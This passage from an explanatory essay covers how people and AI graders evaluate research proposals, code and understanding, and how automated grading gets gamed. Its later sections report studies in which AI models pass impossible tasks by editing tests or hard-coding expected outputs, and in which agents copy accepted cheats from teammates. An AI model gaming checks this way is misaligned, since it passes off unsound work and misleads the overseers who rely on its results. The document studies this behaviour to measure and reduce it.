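The discussion and the confidence filter both mattered a lot. Before discussion, researchers agreed with the preferences of the two they would not be talking to only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% for strongly confident preferences. Averaging the two partners' original scores instead gave 57%, so the conversations seem to have added something beyond averaging. However, the 68% and 57% figures each come from only a few dozen comparisons.

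Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model classify 129 disagreements. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about earlier work. A conversation can fix both problems. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently. These disagreements are harder to settle by talking, like the physics instructors' disagreement about the burden of proof.

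The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the others matched between 41% and 59%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match 77%. The table breaks these figures down for three of the models. In the last two rows, the models could see the question each proposal was answering.

| Test items | Other researchers | Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
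| All 92 | 77% | 60% | 59% | 56% |
| 52 without the four most frequent proposals | 70% | 62% | 52% | 40% |
| 74 comparing answers to different questions | 76% | 69% | 66% | 60% |
| 18 comparing answers to the same question | 82% | 31% | 33% | 67% |

### What 92 pairs can show

Flipping a coin for each of the 92 items would usually give a score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 scored 60%, or 55 correct answers, and coin flips would do at least that well about 4% of the time. But if 19 people flipped coins independently, the chance that at least one would get 55 or more is about even. The top score by itself is therefore weak evidence that any of the models can judge proposals.

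The evidence for Fable 5 is somewhat better. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it kept its score when Baig and colleagues removed the most frequent proposals. Haiku 4.5, a small older model, fell from 56% to 40%. Four proposals appear in ten items each, so misjudging one of them can lower a model's score by up to 11 percentage points.

The wording of the request also changed the ranking. The main results come from asking each model to predict a particular researcher's score. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Haiku 4.5 from 56% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%. I would not use TASTE to choose between these models, because reliably telling a 60% grader from a 55% one would take about 1,500 independent pairs.

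The evidence for a gap between models and researchers is stronger. With samples of this size, the 17-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, or more after accounting for the repeated proposals. Researchers very probably match the labels better than Fable 5 does, but the true gap could be small or very large.

### Is the human figure a ceiling?

A model could in principle score well above 77%. Suppose every item has a right answer, and that the labels and the other researchers' scores are correct equally often and independently. For them to agree 77% of the time, each must be correct about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77), so a perfect judge would match about 87% of the labels. If the confidence filter made the labels more accurate than the other researchers' scores, a perfect judge would match even more of them.

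The 77% is also a rough estimate. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in an item, so Baig and colleagues combined one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. They think this slightly understates agreement. Removing a different set of repeated items would have put the figure between 70% and 82%. The comparison with the models isn't quite equal either, because the researchers had discussed their scores with a colleague and the models had not.

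A score above 77% wouldn't prove better judgement either. Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38, so a model could do well by learning a few people's tastes. When Baig and colleagues showed the models earlier scores and comments, some tried to do this. In one justification, a model described a researcher as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3" and went through the techniques that person tended to like. With these examples, Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%.

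The labels also record what researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked.

### Breaking a paper into small checks

*PaperBench* (Starace and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on replicating 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The benchmark's developers worked with the papers' authors to split each replication into a tree of requirements, with 8,316 pass-or-fail checks in total at the ends of the branches. A check might cover whether the code implements a certain step, whether an experiment ran, or whether a result matches the paper. Each branch gets the weighted average of the scores below it, and the score at the root is the grade.

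Graders have less room to disagree on a narrow question than on "is this a good replication?" The best model grader reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human answers to the checks (F1 accounts for both missed passes and false passes, and 1 is perfect). *Generative-Evaluative Agreement* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence from a 2024 study, in which automatic scoring was 34.8% accurate without a rubric and 50.4% accurate with a detailed human-written one.

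The weights can make the central idea count for too little, though. A check's share of the total is the product of the shares along its path. If the main branch carries half the marks, the next branch a quarter of that half and the check a third of that quarter, the check is worth 1/24 of the grade, or about 4%. Suppose a tree for the lie-detector proposal gives that weight to whether the data separate lying from being ordered to lie. The proposal could fail only that check and still score about 96%. A gate would prevent this, but only if whoever wrote the tree had thought of the flaw.

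PaperBench has some protection against rewarding unsound work because many of its checks concern results, and a replication with a broken method will usually get the wrong numbers. But the agent only has to carry out ideas from papers that have already passed peer review, so its scores are weak evidence of whether a model could recognise a bad idea in a new proposal. Baig and colleagues note that later benchmarks of this kind, such as PostTrainBench (2026), also tend to be limited to work with measurable outcomes or detailed rubrics.

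### Biases that have been measured

Model graders often give different answers when the same two proposals appear in the opposite order. In TASTE, swapping the order moved the stated probability by 4 to 25 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Some of that movement is ordinary randomness. When Baig and colleagues repeated the question without a swap, Fable 5's answers moved by about 4 points, the same as after a swap, while GPT-5.6-luna's moved by 8 points, compared with 17 after a swap. The usual correction is to ask in both orders and average the answers. This removes the bias toward one position but doesn't make up for poor judgement, and models that were more sensitive to order still tended to score worse after averaging (a correlation of −0.46).

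A less familiar bias explains part of the last row of the table. Graders were told to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, because all the proposals did so well enough, but the models still considered it. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications relied mainly on fit to the question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 percentage points, although with 18 items that is only about three more correct answers per model.

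Models also seem to judge proposals by different qualities than researchers do. Baig and colleagues had five models rate which proposal in each item was more important and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their importance ratings (0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings correlated only weakly with the researchers' labels (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings matched the labels better (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly affected their preferences. A grader based on the novelty ratings might match the labels better than a model's overall preference does, but this would need to be tested on new proposals.

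TASTE can't measure the effect of length, since all its proposals are about equally long. The best-known estimate comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), in which Dubois and colleagues told one model to answer briefly or at length and had a model grader compare those answers with the model's normal ones. The win rate was 22.9% for the brief answers and 64.3% for the long ones. They then applied a statistical correction to estimate what the grader would have chosen if both answers had been the same length, which narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%.

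Tone also affects grades. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025) found that model graders, including GPT-4o, penalised answers that expressed doubt. This is a particular problem for grading research, because a good proposal often describes what might go wrong.

### When the same model writes and grades

Models may also favour their own work, as some did when grading proofs. Lee and colleagues studied a system where this would matter, because one model sets programming exercises, imitates students of different abilities to test the exercises, and marks the answers. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 profiles of 150 invented students, with a level from 0 to 1 for each of 24 Python skills. The model wrote code to match each profile, then marked that code without seeing the profile.

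Over 7,788 comparisons, the marks had a correlation of 0.698 with the intended levels and were 0.059 too high on average. Skills that the student was supposed to lack completely got about 0.20. The average hides a wide spread between skills:

| Skill | Correlation between intended level and mark |
|---|---|
| Checking a value before storing it | 0.88 |
| Raising an error | 0.80 |
| Defining a class | 0.62 |
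| Replacing an inherited method | 0.06 |
| Polymorphism (different classes answering the same call in their own ways) | −0.03 |

The skills at the top are easy to see in the code. Those at the bottom depend more on design, and their grades had almost no relation to the intended level. A rubric made of small checks works best for skills that are easy to see in the code.

Lee and colleagues attribute much of the generous marking to the model's preference for its own writing, but also note that it struggled to write convincingly bad code. If it wrote better code than the profile called for, a high mark was correct. Having people mark the same programs would separate the two explanations, which this experiment can't do.

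Lee and colleagues describe the intended level as an outside reference point. They argue that a bias stays hidden only if the errors in writing and marking cancel out, which they consider unlikely. This seems more likely to me than it does to them. If a model has wrongly learned that beginners write tidy code with a few parts missing, it would produce such code as beginner work and then mark it as beginner work. The mark would match the intended level perfectly, even if no real beginner wrote that way. Lee and colleagues do say that such agreement is necessary but not sufficient.

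A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a grader misses the flaw in 30% of unsound proposals. If a second grader independently misses 30%, both will miss the flaw in only 9% of the unsound proposals, and they will agree on 58%. If the second grader misses exactly the same proposals as the first, they will agree on all of them, but both will miss the flaw in 30%.

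This may have affected TASTE itself. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and also did much of the filtering, so the ones that reached the researchers had already passed a model grader. Any remaining flaws were probably hard for models to detect, which would make the benchmark harder for models than a random sample of proposals.

### Anchors outside the model

The most convincing check is to carry out the research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. The score depended on how much computing the model needed to match the result of the best human expert on that problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

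This doesn't contradict TASTE, because Sherburn supplied the problems and the models got results back after every experiment, whereas TASTE requires judging which idea is worth pursuing before anyone has tried it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

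Even with a good anchor, the estimated rate of progress depends on the measure chosen. The leading models in TasteVal have been doubling about every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing efficiency. They double only about every 15 months, with no recent acceleration, when measured by their final scores on the same problems.

Citations are an easier standard to obtain. *TastyBench* (2025) asked models to predict which papers would gather citations faster, and they did badly. *TastyBench* suggests that citation speed may be a flawed measure of good research, plausibly because a paper can attract citations for its fashionable topic or famous authors.

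Graders can also hold reports and analyses to an employer's standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, including the two that lead its index of general capabilities. Checks like this will matter more if models learn to please model graders. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks GPT-6.2 Astra already does this well.

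### Where model graders are worth using

Expert grading takes a lot of time. The timings Baig and colleagues give imply that researchers spent about 90 hours scoring and discussing the proposals, or roughly an hour for each item included in TASTE. PaperBench's model grader cost about $66 per submission, while an expert could need tens of hours to grade one. No university or company could have specialists read everything that AI systems now produce.

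Models can also be more consistent than people. Fable 5's probabilities moved by only about 4 points when it judged the same pair again, while nearly all the King's College graders who failed to notice a duplicate changed at least one of its grades. If a grader is consistent, a correction for a known bias should keep working.

Language models grade best when someone has already worked out what a good answer contains. They came close to experts when they had a reference solution to an olympiad problem, and question-specific rubrics helped them grade code. In TASTE, the rubric raised Fable 5's score from 46% to 60% and Opus 4.8's from 40% to 55%.

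For the lie-detector proposal, a model grader could reliably check that the budget adds up and that the test set is separate from the training data. It might also spot the confusion between lying and following an order, but a clean report would be poor evidence that the design is sound. A small pilot would be much better evidence. The researcher could train the classifier on a few hundred answers and test it on a model that gives false answers without any order to lie.

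## Checking understanding with follow-up questions and changed tasks

Follow-up questions test whether the person who submitted a piece of work understands it, whereas tests, rubrics and proof checkers grade only the work. For example, a researcher who proposes the lie detector should be able to say how it would handle a model that lies without being told to. Someone who has thought the design through will have an answer or at least see the problem, but someone who had a language model write the proposal may not.

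One question can also distinguish between the two kinds of student who might hand in Submission B, the anagram checker that compares sums of character codes. If the grader asks what it returns for "ad" and "bc", a student who believes in the method will be surprised to learn that it calls them anagrams, while one who knew about the flaw and hoped nobody would test such a pair will answer at once.

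### Questions about code

Teachers can ask students to explain what a program is for or to predict its output for a given input. Chen and colleagues scored explanations of this kind from 0 to 6. Predictions are much quicker to mark, but a student can get them right by tracing the program line by line without understanding its purpose.

Even tracing is hard when somebody else wrote the code. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, gave 32 beginners five tasks each. Each task paired a problem description with a possibly incorrect function written by Code Llama, an older Meta model. Students predicted what the function should return according to the description and what it would actually return. In one problem, the function should reverse each word in a list and then sort the list, so that "ab" and "ca" become "ac" and "ba". A faulty version reverses every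 word again after sorting and returns "ca" and "ab". The beginners succeeded on only 32.5% of the tasks. Zi and colleagues list unfamiliar Python and too much trust in the AI's code among the difficulties.

In an oral exam, the examiner can follow up on a vague answer. Hodgkinson (2026), in *The Design of an AI-Integrated, Inquiry-Based Entry-Level Computing Course*, describes interviews with about 100 first-year aerospace students at the University of Colorado Boulder. In the first interview, students had about seven minutes to study a printed program and about seven more to answer questions about it. In the second, they explained the structure and design of code they had submitted themselves. Pass rates rose substantially. Hodgkinson credits both better understanding and familiarity with the format, but the course had no comparison group to separate the two. Interviewing 100 students for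 seven minutes each takes nearly 12 hours, which is feasible twice a term but not every week.

Software can ask some of the same questions without an interviewer. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) proposes generating questions from a student's code once it has passed the tests. *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (2023) describes a trial with the rainfall problem, a beginners' exercise in which students write a program that averages the numbers entered before −999. After submitting a program, students could open a questionnaire with two or three questions, including one that asked them to connect a possible error with the part of the program that might cause it. The question types were fixed, and each could be used only if the program had the structure it required.

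A language model can write questions about any program, but some will be bad. *AutoMCQ* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini to write multiple-choice questions about each submission. It warns students that a question may be wrong and gives them an option that can prompt the lecturer to check it. It uses the questions only for practice.

### Working code that students can't explain

PostCommit, a tool from Loyola Marymount University, brings questions of this kind into a supervised classroom. Forney, Srouji and Willey (2026), in *PostCommit*, describe how it works:

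1. The instructor chooses which part of the assignment to ask about, and what to ask a student who solved it another way.
2. Google's Gemini writes questions about each student's own code, and the instructor checks them.
3. A few days after the deadline, students answer three to five questions in class, usually in ten minutes, with their code on the screen.
4. The software suggests a mark for each answer, which the instructor can change. An answer gets 2 for a precise explanation, 1 for the gist and 0 if it makes no strong connection between the code and the concept.

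In Fall 2025, six classes across four courses used the quizzes. The 130 students in the analysis averaged 89.6% on their programming assignments but 48.4% on the quizzes about those assignments.

| Marks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Quizzes and exams | 0.613 |
| Assignments and exams | 0.267 |
| Quizzes and assignments | 0.147 (not statistically significant) |

The gap between 89.6% and 48.4% looks worse than it is. A student who gave the gist of every answer would score 50%. Students also got full course credit for finishing a quiz and only raffle tickets for good answers, so they had little reason to prepare. The software may also have marked too harshly. The only instructor who edited its marks, who was also one of the researchers, changed about 4% of them in two classes, and the quizzes with changed marks gained 1.2 points on average.

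The correlations are better evidence, because uniformly harsh marking would not affect them. The quizzes measured something that mattered in the exams and that assignment marks mostly missed. That could partly be skill at writing answers under time pressure, as Forney and colleagues acknowledge. Assignment marks were also bunched near the top, which lowers any correlation with them. The study also doesn't show that AI wrote the code students couldn't explain. In two of the courses, students could work in groups of up to three, so one member may have done most of the programming.

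A supervised quiz makes a right answer more informative, but a wrong one can be misleading. Suppose half the students understand their code, supervision cuts the chance of answering correctly without understanding from 0.8 to 0.1, and time pressure raises the chance of answering wrongly despite understanding from 0.1 to 0.3. By the earlier formula, a right answer then raises the probability of understanding to 0.875 instead of 0.53. But a quarter of the students who answer wrongly would still understand their code, so a poor quiz result is a reason to talk to the student rather than to fail the assignment.

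### A video with every paper

Theoretical computer scientists have begun to ask researchers for similar evidence. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and lists 1,665 for 2027. It now requires an author video, which should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the result and the ideas behind the proof. The organisers want speakers who can answer basic questions, since people come to a conference partly to learn from the talks.

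The rules are less clear about how much the video should count. STOC says it mainly evaluates the paper, and reviewers don't have to watch the video. But STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. That is a defensible way to choose speakers, though STOC could turn down a correct and important theorem because its author presents badly. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Lance Fortnow expects the video to confirm that at least one author understands the paper, but worries that judging the video will hurt non-native English speakers.

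Watching each video once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. Reviewers can't interrupt a recording either, so an author could rehearse a good explanation and still be unable to answer a question about it.

### Why a short exam can certify a person

Mancoridis and colleagues formalize their argument that a few questions can certify that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in limited ways. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. People hold only some of the possible interpretations, and these form the set *F*ₕ. A keystone set is a smallest set of examples such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on all of them must be *f*\*.

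The anagram exercise gives a small example. The table shows which pairs of strings someone would accept as anagrams under four interpretations.

| Interpretation of "anagram" | "aab", "abb" | "ad", "bc" | "bx", "ip" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same letters, each the same number of times (correct) | No | No | No |
| Same letters, however often each occurs | Yes | No | No |
| Equal sums of character codes | No | Yes | No |
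| Equal products of character codes | No | No | Yes |

If people held only the first three interpretations, the first two pairs would be a keystone set, because only someone with the correct interpretation would reject both. A model that multiplied the codes would also reject both pairs, but it would accept "bx" and "ip". Mancoridis and colleagues call this appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding", after the facades of Potemkin villages. Their guarantee for models assumes that models and people have the same possible interpretations, but it would hold as long as people also held every interpretation a model might have.

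"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models for potemkins, cases where a model defines a concept correctly but can't use it correctly. It asked each model to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

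| Task after a correct definition | Reported failure rate, all models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 (doubled) | 0.47–0.66 |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 0.23–0.62 |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 0.29–0.52 |

Guessing would get half the examples wrong, so the classification rate is doubled to make guessing score 1. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples.

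Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to judge examples they had just written. Without the doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and o3-mini 1.5%. These contradictions are a problem for the formal argument, which treats a model's interpretation of a concept as a function. A function gives the same answer every time, so a model that contradicts itself has no single interpretation for an exam to identify.

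### Students memorise definitions too

One objection is that people can also recite definitions they can't use. If so, a correct definition doesn't prove that a person understands the concept, and a model that defines a concept and then misuses it may be failing in an ordinary human way. People can also pass longer exams without understanding the material, as Benny did when he passed years of arithmetic tests using his own rules.

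The best reply is that the result does not depend on definitions alone. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated stricter exams that also required several correct classifications, then checked whether the models that passed could answer ten further questions. Longer exams improved the results only modestly. This answers part of the objection, but getting all ten questions right is a demanding standard. A model that got each question right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 35% of the time, so occasional slips could look like a lack of understanding.

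Giving students the same tasks would better show whether people make the same mistakes as models. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not, but they report no human failure rate. The objection therefore weakens their evidence that the failures are peculiar to models, but not their main argument, which it may even support. An exam that students can pass by memorising is a bad exam for students, and a model may have memorised much more than any student.

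The failure rates are for models from early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on current ones. Recent models' perfect scores on Yeltekin's Python questions can't replace a rerun, because those questions were built around known student misconceptions and are much better at ruling out students' mistakes than at finding mistakes no student makes. Yeltekin also had models predict the output without answer options, which leaves more room for unfamiliar errors.

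The same limit applies to the scale that Reid and Vempala propose in *Does GPT Really Get It?* for levels of understanding algorithms. They validated it on undergraduate and graduate students before applying it to language models, a step few benchmarks take. This shows that the scale works for students, but a model could reach a high level in a way that no student would.

Newer models can still be unreliable even with definitions. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by removing a phrase or replacing key words. Most of the five models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, caught the false definitions but also rejected many correct ones. The researchers had expected the models to accept nearly all the correct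 definitions and miss many of the false ones. Some of the rejections may be reasonable, since official definitions can be loose, but a grader who tested only false definitions would have badly overestimated these models.

### Changing the task

A grader can also change the task slightly and see whether the method still works. Changing the numbers or words catches Submission D, which stores its answers, but not a wrong rule applied consistently, such as the two sign errors that cancelled in the quadratic.

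Changing a constraint reveals more about the method. For example, the new task could be to decide whether the first word contains all the letters needed to spell the second, allowing for leftovers. Submission A, which adds one for each letter of the first word and subtracts one for each letter of the second, only needs its last check changed from "every count is zero" to "no count is below zero". Submission B has no similar fix, because requiring the second sum to be no larger than the first would wrongly accept "b" as containing the letter needed to spell "a". But Submission C, which sorts and compares, would also need a new final step, and someone who understands anagrams perfectly well might struggle to write it. Passing a changed task is therefore stronger evidence for a method than failing one is against it.

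*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests whether models answer easy questions consistently, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original and three variants with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

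The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, they scored 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. All five solved every question family at least some of the time, so they didn't lack the ability altogether. Questions about what a picture shows produced 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on these than on text questions.

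Random slips could account for the drop from about 97% to 86%, so it doesn't show that a change of wording makes the models fail. Requiring several right answers lowers anyone's score. A model that slipped at random on 3% of its tries would get four in a row right 88.5% of the time. If it had to answer each of four versions four times, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The models' 86% is close to the first figure and far above the second.

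To find out whether a model depends on familiar wording, a study has to compare its accuracy on originals and variants. That comparison could mislead here, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Some of those errors were probably due to chance, which would make the variants look easier than the originals. The consistency score is still useful to someone deciding whether to use a model unsupervised, because a model that fails on one easy request in 30 will fail several times a day in a busy office, whatever the cause.

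### Asking a model to explain itself

Model developers and graders can also ask a model how it reached an answer. This works reasonably well with students because they can often remember what they were trying to do, although they may also invent an explanation afterwards. A model that is given its own program in a new conversation has only the code, with no record of writing it. Questions like PostCommit's would then test whether the model can read code, much like Hodgkinson's first interview, and would not show how it wrote the program.

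Written reasoning that comes before the answer seems more promising, since the model can use it, but it may not describe what produced the answer. Researchers can test this by altering or removing the reasoning. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning can't have mattered much. In Yu and colleagues' 2026 experiment, answers came to depend less on the reasoning during training in 19 of 40 tasks, even though accuracy improved. The experiment covered only small models and one kind of training, so it doesn't show how often a leading model's explanations are misleading.

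A model's explanation sometimes contradicts its answer. When Ejaz and colleagues read the models' explanations, they found that Claude Opus 4.6 often pointed out a problem with a definition and then accepted the definition anyway. A grader who gave credit for spotting the problem and one who looked only at the verdict would reach opposite conclusions about the same response.

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Suppose the model's explanation for B is that two words are anagrams whenever their character codes have equal sums. A grader can show that this is false with "ad" and "bc", which have equal sums but aren't anagrams, without knowing how the model arrived at that method. If the explanation for C shows that sorting puts the same letters in the same order, the argument is sound even if the model copied the program from its training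 data. The grader learns that C works, but very little about whether the model could solve a different problem.

### Choosing a probe

The right follow-up question or changed task depends on whether the grader wants to learn about the work or about the student or model that produced it. The same question or task can give different information about a student than about a model.

| Probe | With a student | With a model |
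|---|---|---|
| Run the finished program on new inputs | Tests the program | Tests the program |
| Ask why the solution works | Tests the student's understanding, if supervised | Tests the solution, if the grader checks the argument |
| Ask about the maker's own code | Tests understanding, and gives a hint about who wrote it | Tests whether the model can read code |
| Change the task | Tests whether the student can adapt the method | Tests whether the model can adapt the method |
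| Repeat the same task | Difficult, because students remember it | Tests reliability, if each try starts afresh |

A firm that needs one anagram checker can run the program on new inputs and ask for an argument that it always works. The firm has no reason to give the model a changed task, because failing that task would not make the existing program any worse. Changed and repeated tasks matter more if the firm wants the model to write hundreds of small programs that nobody will read. Those tasks should call for programs like the ones the firm will request, since a model can be consistent on anagrams and still make mistakes with dates.

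## How automated graders are gamed

Any automated grader becomes less reliable once the student or model can adapt to it. Gaming means raising a mark without improving what the mark is meant to measure, and it doesn't require intent to deceive. A student who keeps editing a program until the tests pass may only want to finish the assignment, and a language model may just repeat whatever earned a reward in training.

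### Students who rely on the autograder

Many autograders let students submit repeatedly and see their mark each time. *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY* (Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues, 2021) describes the effect on a third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia. Pairs of students submitted a project to an autograder with 42 tests and kept their best mark, so a careless submission carried no penalty. The instructors concluded that students were "learning the grader, not learning the concepts".

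The next term, the instructors penalized each drop in a pair's mark from one submission to the next. The pair permanently lost half the drop, so going from 89% to 87% capped its final mark at 99%. The instructors forgave each pair's largest drop.

| | Autumn 2019, no penalty | Winter 2020, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of students | 163 | 137 |
| Average submissions per pair | 8.96 | 4.62 |
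| Submissions that lowered the mark | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| Median mark | 97% | 96% |
| Mean mark | 92% | 82% |

The median mark hardly changed, but the mean fell by ten points. The penalties averaged only 1.45 points, so most of the fall had another cause. Twelve groups reported stopping at 90–95% because a perfect mark wasn't worth the risk, and one strong pair waited so long to submit that it missed the deadline. Baniassad and colleagues suspect that free resubmission had inflated the earlier marks. Weaker pairs may also have lost feedback that was helping them learn.

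The penalty may not explain all of the drop in submissions. The instructors also removed a 12-hour wait between marks, stopped giving marks for test coverage and supplied some basic tests. The 2019 count includes code that students uploaded without asking for a mark. Still, 83 of the 241 students who answered a survey said they had tested their own work more, which was the purpose of the penalty. In the same survey, 50 students reported stress.

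In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built BABEL, a program that turned a few keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. Commercial essay-marking software gave BABEL's essays high scores. The marking software measured features that usually accompany good writing, such as long words and varied sentences, and BABEL produced those features without making an argument.

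### Why more attempts let more unsound work through

Repeated attempts can leave much of the accepted work unsound, even if nobody learns anything about the grader. Suppose a grader accepts all sound work and wrongly accepts 5% of unsound attempts. A solver facing 100 problems gets 50 right the first time but can produce only unsound attempts on the other 50. It tries something new each time, and the grader's errors are independent, so each new attempt at those problems has another 5% chance of being accepted.

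Suppose a solver can solve 50 of 100 problems, and the grader accepts every sound solution but also has a 5% chance of accepting each unsound one. With one try per problem, the grader accepts 50 sound solutions and, on average, 2.5 unsound ones, so 4.8% of the accepted work is unsound. With up to twenty tries, the chance that an unsolved problem gets an accepted attempt rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The grader then accepts about 32 unsound solutions, or 39% of the accepted work. If the solver could solve only 20 of the problems, the unsound share would be 17% with one try and 72% with up to twenty.

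The grader is as accurate on the twentieth attempt as on the first. The unsound share rises because the solver drops the problems it has solved and keeps submitting attempts at the others. If every attempt at every problem had the same 50% chance of being sound, the share would stay at 4.8% no matter how many attempts the solver had.

The example assumes that errors are independent, which is a strong assumption. Twenty versions of Submission B, the anagram checker that compares sums of character codes, would probably all pass or all fail the same tests, so extra tries would get less unsound work past the tests than in the example. A solver that learns from each rejection could get more past them.

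### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks that no honest attempt could solve. The tasks came from existing benchmarks, with the tests changed to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a test might expect 5 where the specification requires 4. The "conflicting" version keeps the right test and adds the wrong one, so the tests also contradict each other.

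The main instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A pass therefore meant the model had broken the specification or tampered with the tests. Models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure.

On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting versions and o3 49%, and the average for all eight models was 38%. Rates were much lower on 103 short contest problems from LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that recognised a test and returned the expected result, much as Submission D returns stored answers.

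On the contest problems, replacing looser instructions with strict ones cut GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting versions from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. One of the looser sets of instructions also told models to pass all the tests, so a model that did so was obeying one of two incompatible orders. The rates under strict instructions are therefore better evidence of disobedience.

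Letting models stop and request human help worked better on those tasks. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. An ordinary benchmark with faulty tests gives no credit for such a request, so it favours models that satisfy the tests.

### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

Newer models also vary widely in how often they cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents worked on similar problems, each with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' earlier code, each piece labelled accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

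The table shows how the share of agents that cheated depended on the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% cheating rate for gpt-5.6-luna agents in teams is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because the team instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

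Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the other experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna, so their results may not apply to other models. The experiments also don't establish a ranking of companies, since a study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

An accepted cheat gives other agents working code and a sign that cheating is allowed, and both seem to matter. When a note said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record cheated too. Rejecting a cheat therefore offers limited protection if other agents can still read it. Removing the code from the shared record would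 be a sensible precaution. Warnings also helped. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning from an honest agent and two after a second.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after the cheat appeared. When honest agents posted warnings, the figure was 12%. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. How far a cheat spreads evidently depends heavily on the task, and two problems are too few to give a typical rate.

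### Revising a proof until the grader accepts it

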